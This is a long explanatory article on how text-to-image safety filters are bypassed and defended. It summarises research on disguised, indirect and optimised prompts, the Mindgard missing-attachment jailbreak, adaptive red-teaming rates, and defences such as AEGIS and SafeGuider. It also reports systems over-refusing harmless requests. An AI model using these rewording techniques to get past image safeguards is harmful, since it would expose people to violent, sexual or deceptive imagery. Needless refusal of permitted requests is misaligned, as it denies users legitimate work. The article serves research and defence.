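Rewording a prohibited request can change the outcome because developers build the filter and the generator from different material. A filter learns from texts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, or applies a written policy. A generator learns from captioned pictures, and captions describe the same scene in many ways. Someone who posts a photograph of a kite may write only about its shape, its string or the wind. After training on millions of such captions, the generator can produce the same picture from many different sentences. To predict the result, a filter would need all the same associations, which only the generator fully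 contains.

A developer also cannot check every prompt in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but the generator produces an image for each one. If only one in a trillion were a safety failure, there would still be about 10^82 failures. The developer has to block every prompt in D, because a determined user needs only one that the filter misses.

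### From nonsense words to political scenes

SneakyPrompt, a project at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, provided an early demonstration. According to MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023), the researchers found text that looked like nonsense to people but passed the safety filters of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 and produced violent or sexual pictures. A generator can draw from the embeddings of fragments with no dictionary meaning, but a filter designed for ordinary language has little basis for classifying them. The team also found that some combinations of ordinary English words had the same effect, so rejecting words that are not in a dictionary would not have solved the problem.

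By the time MIT Technology Review published its article, the team's prompts no longer produced such pictures on DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained vulnerable, and people could run their own copies of it. Both generators are now obsolete, and filters based on language models interpret text much better than the filters of 2023 did.

Better interpretation has not removed the mismatch. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (January 2026) describes a study of 240 prompts for misleading political scenes involving 36 public figures. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 240 in plain English, but disguised versions succeeded in up to 86% of cases with one of the three chat models tested, and in 68% and 76% with the other two.

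All three chat models used the same image generator, gpt-image-1, which could evidently draw most of these scenes. The perfect score on plain prompts therefore measured only the filter. A tester who tried only plain prompts would have concluded that the system was safe.

A strict system instruction stopped every disguised attempt, but in some cases it also blocked every harmless political prompt in the test. It caught the disguised requests by blocking a much wider range of prompts, including more harmless ones.

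### Blocked words and erased names

The simplest kind of filter is a list of forbidden words. It blocks prompts that contain those words, but the generator can draw the same picture from a prompt that uses different ones. Adding more words helps only until the list starts to block ordinary requests, and no list can include every description of a scene.

Concept erasure makes D smaller instead, usually by breaking the link between a name for the unwanted content and images of it. But other descriptions may still produce such images. The parts of the network that draw skin also draw portraits and swimmers, so the developer cannot simply remove them.

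*AEGIS*, a paper from researchers at Fudan University and Alibaba, measures how much prohibited content remains after these methods are applied. It tests defences with undisguised prompts from I2P and with indirect prompts, which use innocent-looking descriptions to obtain a prohibited picture. The paper calls these descriptions "visual synonyms". By definition, the text encoder places an indirect prompt closer to a harmless sentence than to an openly prohibited one. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity with some of the defences, and the last two columns show the reductions.

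| Defence | Where it acts | Nudity, undisguised prompts | Nudity, indirect prompts | Reduction, undisguised | Reduction, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 98% | – | – |
| SafeGuider | Prompt embedding | 7% | 37% | 84% | 62% |
| SAFREE | Prompt embedding | 13% | 44% | 71% | 55% |
| ESD-u | Generator's weights | 39% | 80% | 13% | 18% |
| UCE | Generator's weights | 18% | 30% | 60% | 69% |
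| Receler | Added eraser module | 8% | 20% | 82% | 80% |

*AEGIS* describes indirect prompts as a structural blind spot of existing defences. The reductions in nudity support that for the two methods that act on the prompt's embedding, since both did worse when the text looked innocent, but not for the three erasure methods, which removed roughly the same proportion from both kinds of prompt. More nudity remained with the indirect prompts after erasure, but they also produced more than twice as much before any defence was applied.

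Another experiment in the paper suggests that erasure depends heavily on the examples a developer supplies. When the researchers retrained the erasure method ESD with indirect prompts, its failure rate on nudity prompts of that type fell from 80% to zero, with only a small loss of picture quality. Erasure can therefore work against indirect prompts if the developer knows what they look like, but the experiment leaves open whether it would work against kinds missing from the examples.

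### What an output classifier leaves open

An output classifier examines the picture, so rewording the prompt doesn't directly affect its answer. A prohibited picture now gets through only if the prompt filter misses the prompt and the classifier misses the picture. In OpenAI's layer-by-layer test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image layer would have caught 83% of the violating images that the prompt layer missed.

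The other 17% show that the classifier also makes errors of its own. Rewording a prompt can affect these errors indirectly, because it may lead to a different kind of picture. Suppose the resort's classifier catches 99% of toy kites and misses only the 1% drawn in one rare style. The average guest would almost never get a toy kite past it, but a guest who discovered that style would succeed every time. A classifier's average miss rate can therefore greatly understate the risk from someone looking for its misses.

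Repeated attempts also give a prohibited picture more chances to get past the classifier. In cases of functional visual harm, the picture may contain nothing the classifier can detect.

### Inside the generator

A defence can also act between the prompt and the finished picture. *AEGIS* takes this approach, first examining when in the process an innocent-looking prompt starts to produce prohibited content.

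The network that removes noise from a picture contains many attention heads. Each head combines information from the prompt, or from other parts of the picture, and adds a contribution to the result. Because each layer adds these contributions together, researchers can examine each one separately. The researchers first gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a plain description of the prohibited content and recorded every head's contribution as a reference, which they called the anchor. They then ran openly harmful, indirect and harmless prompts, and measured the cosine similarity between each head's contribution and the anchor at every step.

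The indirect prompts looked like the harmless ones in the early steps of generation, but moved towards the openly harmful ones in the middle steps. The prohibited meaning was therefore hard to detect in the text but became visible inside the generator before the picture was finished. This is expected if the filter and the generator respond to the prompt in different ways.

To find out which heads were responsible, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones using these similarities. The training penalised the model for every measurement it relied on:

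quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

A larger λ forces more weights to zero, so only the most informative measurements remain. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance.

The researchers checked this by collecting, for each of the five most important heads, the 20 cases in which it most resembled the anchor. When the prompts were a mixture of indirectly unsafe and harmless ones, 96 of these 100 cases were unsafe for violence and all 100 were unsafe for nudity. For five randomly chosen heads, the counts were 19 and 9. When the unsafe prompts were openly harmful, the counts were 100 for both subjects with the important heads, and 56 and 63 with the random heads. Openly harmful prompts apparently affect much more of the network, which makes them easier to detect.

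The defence then changes the contribution of the important heads whenever it resembles the anchor. If v is a head's contribution, |v| is its length, a is the anchor and â is the anchor scaled to length 1, the rule is:

new contribution = v − α × ω × |v| × â

ω = cosine similarity of v and a ÷ β, limited to between 0 and 1

The constant α sets the maximum strength of the push, and β sets the similarity at which the push reaches it. With invented settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a contribution of length 1 and similarity 0.6 would get the full push, and its component towards the anchor would go from 0.6 to −0.4. A contribution of the same length with similarity 0.1 would get a fifth of the push, and its component would go from 0.1 to −0.1. A contribution with zero similarity would not change.

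Setting both constants to 1 would merely remove the part that points towards the anchor. In the researchers' tests, weakening the rule in this direction left some of the prohibited content in place, so their version pushes the picture away from that content.

The next table shows how often the generators produced prohibited images, with and without the defence. The researchers chose the heads using indirect prompts, so the other prompts test the defence on attack types it was not designed for. "Optimised" prompts are those a program reworded to get past safeguards.

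| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS | FLUX.1, unprotected | FLUX.1, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, indirect | 98% | 3% | 85.4% | 39.7% |
| Nudity, undisguised | 45% | 2% | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| Nudity, optimised (first set) | 73% | 1% | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Nudity, optimised (second set) | 94% | 9% | 86.3% | 47.8% |
| Violence, indirect | 65% | 0% | 57.9% | 26.3% |
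| Violence, undisguised | 13% | 1% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Violence, optimised (second set) | 49% | 3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the defence worked almost as well on the unfamiliar attack types as on the indirect prompts. This is good evidence that different wordings use some of the same attention heads to produce a prohibited picture. However, the samples are small. The published percentages are consistent with 89 indirect prompts for nudity and 121 for violence, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5% despite the observed failure rate of zero.

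The results for FLUX.1 are considerably weaker, and they matter more for present systems because its design is much newer. Even after the researchers identified the important heads again for this model, about 40% of the indirect nudity prompts and 26% of the indirect violence prompts still succeeded. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Almost all the nudity rates for protected versions of FLUX.1 correspond to whole numbers of images out of 67, while the unprotected rate for indirect prompts corresponds to 76 out of 89, so the two may come from different sets of prompts. The unprotected rate of 86.3% for violence is identical to the one for nudity and may be a copying error.

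In a control experiment, the researchers intervened on random heads and produced the problem that Kil and colleagues described, in which a ruined generator passes a safety check. Prohibited images almost disappeared, but so did recognisable pictures. The FID score, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from about 69 to 260 in the nudity test and 549 in the violence test. It stayed between 66 and 69 when the researchers intervened on the heads they had selected. The choice of heads matters mainly because it keeps the rest of the picture intact. The defence also increased the time needed to generate an image from 3.1 to 4.0 seconds.

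The researchers also tested their defence against an attacker who had full access to the model and knew which heads the defence monitored. The attack reduced the activity that triggers the defence, yet almost no prohibited images appeared. However, the attack optimised prompts to avoid the heads and stay close to the original text, without directly rewarding prohibited images. An attack that did reward them directly might succeed more often.

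The main tests treat nudity and violence separately, so they do not show whether protecting against many categories at once would cause the interference that Xiang and colleagues found in safety guidance. The method also needs access to the generator's internal calculations, which the operator of a hosted service has but an outside company does not. Someone running an open-weight model could turn the method off.

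### Are newer models easier to bypass?

Researchers at White Circle, a Paris company, developed RISE, an automated adaptive test that searches for ways to obtain prohibited pictures. In a September 2026 preprint, Kharlapenko and colleagues report that people confirmed explicit nudity for 13.3% of the final prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three images violated the nudity rule.

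These rates come from the last stage of the search, when the team used only the approaches that had worked best. In the earlier stage, the confirmed rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 1.5%. The rate for the image service Leonardo.ai was 40.1% at that stage, so hosted services' safeguards evidently vary widely.

The same generator could also be much weaker in other categories. Kharlapenko and colleagues estimate success rates for GPT-Image-2 of 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful or dehumanising images. They multiplied an automated count by the share of flagged images that people confirmed in a sample, so these estimates are less certain than the figure for nudity. DALL·E 3 had the opposite pattern for self-injury, with a confirmed rate of only 0.9%.

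White Circle later tested two newer models, which reportedly failed more than twice as often as their predecessors. EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reports that GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed on 7.8% of attempts and Nano Banana 2.1 on 20.7%. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* confirms that these tests came after the original ones, and the preprint does not include their results.

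OpenAI's own test gives a different picture for Flare, as the table shows.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| White Circle, nudity | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |
| White Circle, nudity | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI, sexual prompts | Images 2.0: 2.07% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 1.04% |
| OpenAI, all categories | Images 2.0: 1.64% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 1.41% |

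The failure rates from White Circle and OpenAI are closer than they look, because White Circle allowed three images per prompt. If each image had an independent and equal chance of failure, White Circle's rates of 3.3% and 7.8% per prompt would correspond to about 1.1% and 2.7% per image. The direction of the change is harder to reconcile. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. Its figures for sexual prompts probably represent four failures for the older model and two for Flare, which is weak evidence of an improvement but gives no sign that the failure rate doubled.

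Both results could be correct, since OpenAI's test was fixed and White Circle's was adaptive. A new model can do slightly better on the known prompts in D while a search finds more new prompts that the filter does not cover. OpenAI limits its findings to the prompts and configurations it tested.

White Circle suggests two possible reasons for this, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have prioritized capability over protection. Neither has been proven. The first fits the mismatch well, because a generator that understands more descriptions has a larger D, and the filter has to improve just to keep up. It is also consistent with the close relationship between faithfulness to the prompt and harm in FVH-Bench. The second concerns the companies' decisions, so failure rates alone cannot confirm it.

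The increase may also have a more mundane explanation, such as a change in the counting rule. The preprint's figures include only images that people confirmed, while EURweb says only that the later evaluation's criteria were calibrated against human reviewers. If the later figures are automated counts, they should be compared with the preprint's automated rates of 5.1% for GPT-Image-2 and 15.8% for Nano Banana 2. The failure rates would then have risen by about 54% and 31%, respectively, instead of more than doubling.

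The search itself may have become more effective. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that what they learn from one model can help them start a search on another. If White Circle did this for the later tests, the newer models were tested harder than the older ones. A fair comparison would repeat the search on the older models, starting with the same information.

Part of the increase could also reflect a difference between product lines, since Flare may not be an exact successor to GPT-Image-2. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* describes Flare as the faster of the two 2.5 models, with Sunburst intended for precise work. Sunburst failed less often than Flare in OpenAI's test, but the press reports give no White Circle result for Sunburst.

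The way White Circle accessed the models is a less convincing explanation. Infobae reports that the company used a public API, where ChatGPT's upstream checks may not apply. That could make White Circle's rates higher than OpenAI's, but it would explain an increase from one OpenAI model to the next only if the API's protections had also changed.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the increases. The final stage in the preprint covered roughly 500 prompts per model, and if the later tests were of similar size, sampling error would rarely produce increases this large. However, prompts from the same search tend to resemble one another, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 unrelated prompts. A second search on the same model might also give a noticeably different rate.

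White Circle sells software that checks what goes into and comes out of AI models, according to Nolan (2026) in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, so it benefits commercially if customers doubt the protections that developers provide. Its founder, Denis Shilov, also wants governments to require independent testing, Infobae reports. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in good results for its own products, and its head of developer experience is among White Circle's investors.

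Human review reduced White Circle's success rates by 35% to 45%, and the preprint reports both the reduced and the automated figures. The company also plans to release its code, which would let others repeat the tests. The rates for the older models therefore deserve more confidence than those for Flare and Nano Banana 2.1, which come from press reports that give little detail about the method. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions about the findings, according to Watson.

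The comparison is out of date for OpenAI's current service. Neither set of results covers Images 2.6, which PCQuest reports the company released on 4 November 2026.

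## What happens when a prompt is ambiguous?

The generator draws one reading of the prompt, often without asking the user which one they meant. This rarely matters, but if one reading is prohibited, the user may get a disturbing picture they didn't want, or a filter may refuse a request that would have produced a harmless picture. In their January 2026 report, Ma and colleagues identify ambiguity as a weakness, but they don't score ambiguous prompts separately in any of their three image tests. The evidence has to come from other studies, which have measured mistaken refusals much better than unwanted pictures.

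### Four kinds of ambiguity

The simplest kind of ambiguity is a word with two senses, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. The rest of the prompt usually shows which one the user means.

A prompt can also leave out the detail that decides whether the picture is allowed. Suppose a guest at the seaside resort asks for "families having fun on the beach". Every word is clear, but the prompt doesn't specify what is in the sky. The generator may add a forbidden toy kite because photographs of people enjoying the beach often contain one.

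Sometimes a prompt makes the picture clear but leaves its purpose in doubt. The resort's safety officer might need a drawing of a toy kite for the sign that announces the ban, and a guest could want an identical drawing for fun. Pictures of wounds and nudity raise the same problem because they can be used in medicine, news and art. OpenAI's exceptions to its limits on extreme gore include science and news, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake...*, so a monitor cannot apply the rule from the picture alone.

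A picture and a caption that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a photograph of a deep harbour is fine, and so is a sign that reads "Shallow water, safe for children", but someone could drown if the sign were placed beside the harbour.

These problems need different remedies. More context helps clarify a word with two senses, and asking the user can supply a missing detail. Asking about the user's purpose is less reliable because the user may lie. To catch a misleading caption, a system needs to check the words and the scene together.

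### Hidden intentions and absent ones

Someone who writes an ambiguous prompt, unlike someone who writes an adversarial one, may have no bad intent for a filter to detect. Suppose 1,000 users submit the same ambiguous prompt, none of them wants a prohibited image, and the generator produces one 3% of the time. About 30 of them would get a prohibited image. A better generator or output classifier would help prevent this, but suspending the users' accounts would not.

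The distinction also affects when a refusal is sensible. Let p be the chance that a request leads to a harmful picture, h the cost of letting such a picture through, and c the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing is better than proceeding if:

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (c + h)

If a harmful picture is 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the service should refuse whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1%, even though nearly 99 of every 100 refusals close to that threshold would be mistakes. A short question inconveniences the user less than a refusal, so it can be the best choice when the request's intent is unclear. This works with honest users, but someone disguising a harmful request will give whatever answer gets the picture.

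Once people learn that a vague prompt tends to produce prohibited pictures, some will type it for that reason.

### The missing attachment

In 2026, Android Authority reported that ChatGPT produced strange and often frightening pictures when someone asked it to work on an attached image without attaching one, a fault that a user had publicised on X. Researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, then changed the instruction slightly and obtained pictures that were violent, sexualised or both. Mindgard published its findings on 22 June.

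The company had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated message, IBTimes UK reports. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they said minor changes got around the block. After the BBC asked about the findings, OpenAI said it had added more safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers replied that further small changes still produced worrying material.

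OpenAI attributed part of the problem to prompts that mention an attachment when none exists, according to The Indian Express. The company said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image instead of inventing one. That is a better remedy than blocking specific wording because it stops the guessing that causes the problem.

The version of the prompt that spread on X is a better example of ambiguity than Mindgard's, since many people presumably typed it out of curiosity. Mindgard's researchers had adjusted the wording and found that they could push ChatGPT towards worse results, which makes their version partly adversarial. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, still called the instruction innocent-looking and said it did not specify the content of the pictures.

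Malwarebytes points out that neither OpenAI's text check nor its check of the finished picture stopped Mindgard's prompt. The prompt gave the text check little to flag, but the output check's failure is harder to excuse. ChatGPT titled one image "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the system apparently had an accurate description of it. The output check may have failed because gore is acceptable in news and history, and a monitor without information about an image's purpose can't reliably judge whether to block it. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

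It is also unclear why the generator filled the gap with violence. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, argues that the pictures reflect ChatGPT's training data. That fits how generators supply missing details, but it does not explain why ChatGPT drew injured people instead of ordinary portraits.

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok and provided a video. Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried the prompt, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The two accounts are compatible because, if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten in a row would all fail about 35% of the time. The press accounts of both cases give no success rate, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. Mindgard also has a commercial interest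 in drawing attention to such faults.

### Pictures that contain words

Older image generators could not spell, which limited the harm a caption could do. As they improved, researchers began to test combinations of words and pictures. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Lai and colleagues built MPUP, a dataset of 1,400 prompts. Each prompt asks for a scene and some visible text that are acceptable separately but harmful together. The categories are hate speech (500 prompts), physical harm (400), fraud (300) and pornography (200).

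The researchers had GPT-4 write candidate prompts, removed any in which the scene or the text was unsafe by itself, and kept the strongest 10% for each subject. They then tested nine generators. The share of harmful images ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion, an early safety method built into Stable Diffusion, to 69.1% for an open model called OpenDalle. The rate for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was 68.2%, but that counts only the 76.9% of images that passed OpenAI's filters. As a share of all prompts, it was about 52%. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

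Much of the difference in how often the generators produced harmful images came from how well they could render text. At least some of the requested text appeared correctly in 3.3% of Safe Latent Diffusion's images and 50.4% of DALL·E 3's. Across the nine generators, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.97 between this share and the share of harmful images. Safe Latent Diffusion therefore looked safe largely because its lettering was illegible. FVH-Bench later found a similar link between capability and functional visual harm.

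The exact rates are doubtful because GPT-4o judged the images. On 482 human-labelled images, it recognised 72.9% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 24.3% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe images at that rate for every generator, none could have scored below 24.3%, yet Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4%. GPT-4o's error rate must have varied between generators, so small differences in their scores are meaningless.

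Offensive words in an image can also be a problem when the scene itself is harmless. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) introduced ToxicBench, which combines 437 offensive words with 218 harmless settings such as signs and T-shirts. To detect the words in finished images, they tested two image classifiers and a third method that used software to read the text and passed it to a toxic-language detector. The table shows the share of offensive images each method caught.

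| Generator | Multiheaded Detector (image) | Stable Diffusion's filter (image) | Text reader and toxicity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |

Reading the text in the images worked best, especially with FLUX, which spells most accurately. With the other generators, small spelling errors often kept the software from recognising an insult that a person could still read. The toxicity detector flagged every word in the typed prompts, as expected, because the researchers had used the same detector to choose the words.

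A prompt filter works better against openly offensive words than against phrases whose meaning depends on the picture. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a disease whose name is also slang for a sexual preference for people of a particular ethnicity. The name is a medical term when it appears on a hospital wall, but it can be an insult when it appears next to certain people. The toxicity detectors the researchers tried missed such phrases.

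The team also retrained Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders to replace offensive words with harmless ones, and claims that this damaged offensive text more than twice as much as ordinary text. Its measure of spelling errors supports the claim, rising by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for ordinary ones. But its score for how well the letters in the picture match the requested word fell more for ordinary words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from 92.6 to 69.1).

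### Legitimate requests that get refused

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as requests for violent-sounding scenes in video games. The prompts cover nine categories, and a matching set contains 1,785 harmful prompts.

A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by adapting questions that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake, and then removed any that it considered harmful. People who checked samples of 100 remaining prompts per category agreed that more than 92% were harmless. The researchers kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the benchmark measures performance on hard cases. An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals.

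The table gives the averages for five systems on 1,800 of the harmless prompts and on the harmful set. DALL·E 3 appears twice because the researchers tested it both through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and in ChatGPT, where they used 100 prompts per category.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or drawn harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
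| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and groups of categories. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. It holds for a given filter, which can only be made stricter or more lenient, but a more accurate filter can handle both kinds of prompt better. DALL·E 3's API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both harmless and harmful prompts.

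DALL·E 3 refused harmful prompts about 3.1 times as often as harmless ones through its API, but only 1.5 times as often in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version was stricter, and it stopped more harmful requests mainly by refusing more prompts of all kinds. In the category of illegal activities, it refused a larger share of harmless prompts (74%) than harmful ones (67%). FLUX1.1 Pro also refused harmless prompts more often in this category. In one case, a system refused a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic version.

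The type of safeguard also affects which legitimate users have their prompts refused. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on an image classifier for sexual and violent content, refused 86.5% of harmless violence prompts but only 3% of harmless prompts about organisations' public information. ChatGPT refused 34% and 91%, respectively.

The benchmark also roughly estimates how often harmless prompts produce unwanted images. Three vision-language models voted on whether each image was harmful. Depending on the system, between 0% and 6% of images in the sexual and violent categories were judged harmful, though some of these may be false alarms. All five systems are now old, so the rates describe 2025 rather than current services.

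One way to reduce refusals is to reword refused prompts automatically. When a language model did this for harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 48% to 2%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones:

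harmful prompts: 1,000, of which the filter catches 950 and misses 50

legitimate prompts: 999,000, of which the filter blocks 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked prompts, or 8.7%, are harmful. If 10% of all prompts were harmful, the same filter would block 95,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 legitimate ones, so 91% of its blocks would be correct. A filter that looks precise in a test with many harmful prompts can therefore block mostly legitimate ones in ordinary use.

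Making the filter stricter quickly increases the number of legitimate prompts it blocks. If the service cut the number of harmful prompts it missed from 50 to 25 and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3%, it would block another 19,980 legitimate prompts, or about 800 for each additional harmful one caught.

Mistaken blocks can also be much more common for particular users than an average of 1% suggests. If only 2% of legitimate prompts concerned sensitive subjects, and all the mistaken blocks fell on them, half of those prompts would be blocked. A nurse who needed pictures of wounds would find the service unreliable, even though most customers would notice no problem.

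### Should the limits depend on the user?

One response to ambiguous prompts is to set different limits for different users. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a single standard restricts some people too much and protects others too little. A medical teacher may need accurate anatomy that a general filter would treat as explicit, while a parent may want stricter limits for a child.

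Their method trains a generator to respond to a user profile as well as a prompt. The team invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, religion and health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what each would accept. For each sensitive subject, the team made one harmful picture and one safe alternative. The training rewarded the harmful picture if the user's profile allowed the subject and the safe one if the profile banned it. When the prompt itself was safe, the training always rewarded the safe picture.

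The original generator stays unchanged. The researchers add a small network, called an adapter, that converts the profile into a second contribution at each point where the prompt influences the picture:

combined contribution = contribution from the prompt + contribution from the profile

This makes generation about 6% slower and takes 16 kilobytes of storage per user. Lei and colleagues report that permissive profiles improved picture quality, while restrictive ones suppressed harmful content better than several fixed safeguards did. The adapter also followed users' limits more closely than a language model that rewrote their prompts. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, both much older than the generators in current commercial services.

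The main weakness of this evidence is that the users are invented. Human annotators agreed well with the synthetic preferences (kappa of 0.83), but this does not show that real people with those attributes want those limits. Two people of the same age and religion can have very different tastes, so a system that infers tastes from these attributes is applying a stereotype. It also needs sensitive personal information that a simple settings menu would not. A teenager can also claim to be an adult, so permissive profiles need a reliable check on who is using them.

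The strongest objection to varying safety limits by user is that the user is often not the person at risk. A user's tolerance for nudity doesn't tell us whether a neighbour consented to a fake nude. Lei and colleagues accept this in part, and keep the same limits for everyone on illegal content, intellectual property and political content. But they let limits on hate and harassment vary by user, although the people targeted by a hateful picture have no say in the user's profile.

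Personal limits make most sense when only the viewer's preferences matter. When people need images for their job, a service could set a policy for the group instead. Cheng and colleagues adapted their benchmark to a provider that lets one group of users request copyrighted works only if the author is dead. A hospital could likewise let its teaching staff generate surgical pictures without asking about anyone's religion or health.

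## Which defences hold, and what do they cost?

Several defences stop nearly all the ready-made adversarial prompts in their designers' tests. They usually look weaker when the prompts are unfamiliar, or when researchers count the prohibited pictures still generated rather than the prompts a detector missed. Defences that change how the generator handles every prompt can also damage ordinary pictures, and the usual quality scores understate that damage. Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, so they are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how safe a current service is.

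### Judging and editing the prompt's embedding

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that works between the text encoder and the generator. The encoder adds a marker after the last word of every prompt, and the marker's embedding draws on all the other tokens, so it acts as a summary of the prompt. A small neural network, the recogniser, turns this summary into a safety score between 0 and 1.

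If the score is above 0.5, the generator uses the prompt unchanged. Otherwise, the program removes tokens, starting with those that lower the score most, and tries different combinations to find a version with a score of at least 0.8 whose embedding still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The user then gets a harmless picture related to the request instead of a refusal.

The researchers trained the recogniser on part of a collection of 9,275 harmless and 10,585 adversarial prompts. They tested it on the rest, which are the same kinds of prompts, and on prompts from other collections. As before, "optimised" prompts are those a program reworded to get past safeguards. The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

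| Test prompts | Unsafe prompts the recogniser missed | Reduction in detected nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, natural wording | 2.05% | 86.6% |
| Familiar, optimised | 1.12% | 93.3% |
| Unfamiliar, I2P | 5.48% | 83.3% |
| Unfamiliar, SneakyPrompt | 2.78% | 88.5% |
| Unfamiliar, optimised (first set) | 0.01% | 81.7% |
| Unfamiliar, optimised (second set) | 0.46% | 82.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a maximum attack success rate of 5.48%, comes from the middle column and counts prompts the recogniser missed, not prohibited pictures. In the last row, the recogniser missed about one prompt in 218, yet more than a sixth of the detected nudity remained. Almost all of it must have come from prompts that the program had flagged and edited, so the editing is weaker than the recognition. A service that blocked flagged prompts instead would be safer but would no longer offer harmless alternatives.

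Results from two rival teams support the figures for images. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeGuider cut the rate of unsafe images for sexual prompts from 72.6% to 11.4%, a reduction of 84%. In the *AEGIS* tests, the reduction was also 84% for undisguised nudity prompts, but only 62% for indirect ones.

Qi and colleagues also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. They adapted the second set of optimised prompts, and the share that both passed the recogniser and produced nudity rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. Prompts changed enough to look safe had usually lost the prohibited content. This is encouraging, but the test started from one kind of prompt and left out pictures from edited prompts, so it provides little evidence about the indirect wordings that did best against SafeGuider elsewhere.

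Ordinary users lose little, because the recogniser wrongly flagged only 0.70% of familiar harmless captions and 0.15% of unfamiliar ones, and passed every other harmless prompt to the generator unchanged. The delay is harder to judge. Qi and colleagues report an average of 12 extra seconds on top of 65 seconds for generation, while Jing and colleagues measured 6.25 seconds per image with SafeGuider and 0.58 without it. The search probably takes several seconds however fast the generator is, so it adds proportionally more time on a fast one.

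### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can also rewrite the request in words. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, presented a system called VALOR at the AAAI conference in 2026. It checks each prompt in four ways:

- It looks for words on a blocklist.
- It compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases.
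- It looks for combinations that break social norms, such as an unsuitable act in a solemn place.
- It analyses the grammar for prohibitions, because a generator asked for a sign that forbids toy kites may simply draw a toy kite.

If any of VALOR's checks flags a prompt, a language model rewrites it under instructions for that type of risk. An output classifier then screens the picture. If the picture is still unsafe, VALOR generates it again with instructions to use a safer artistic style.

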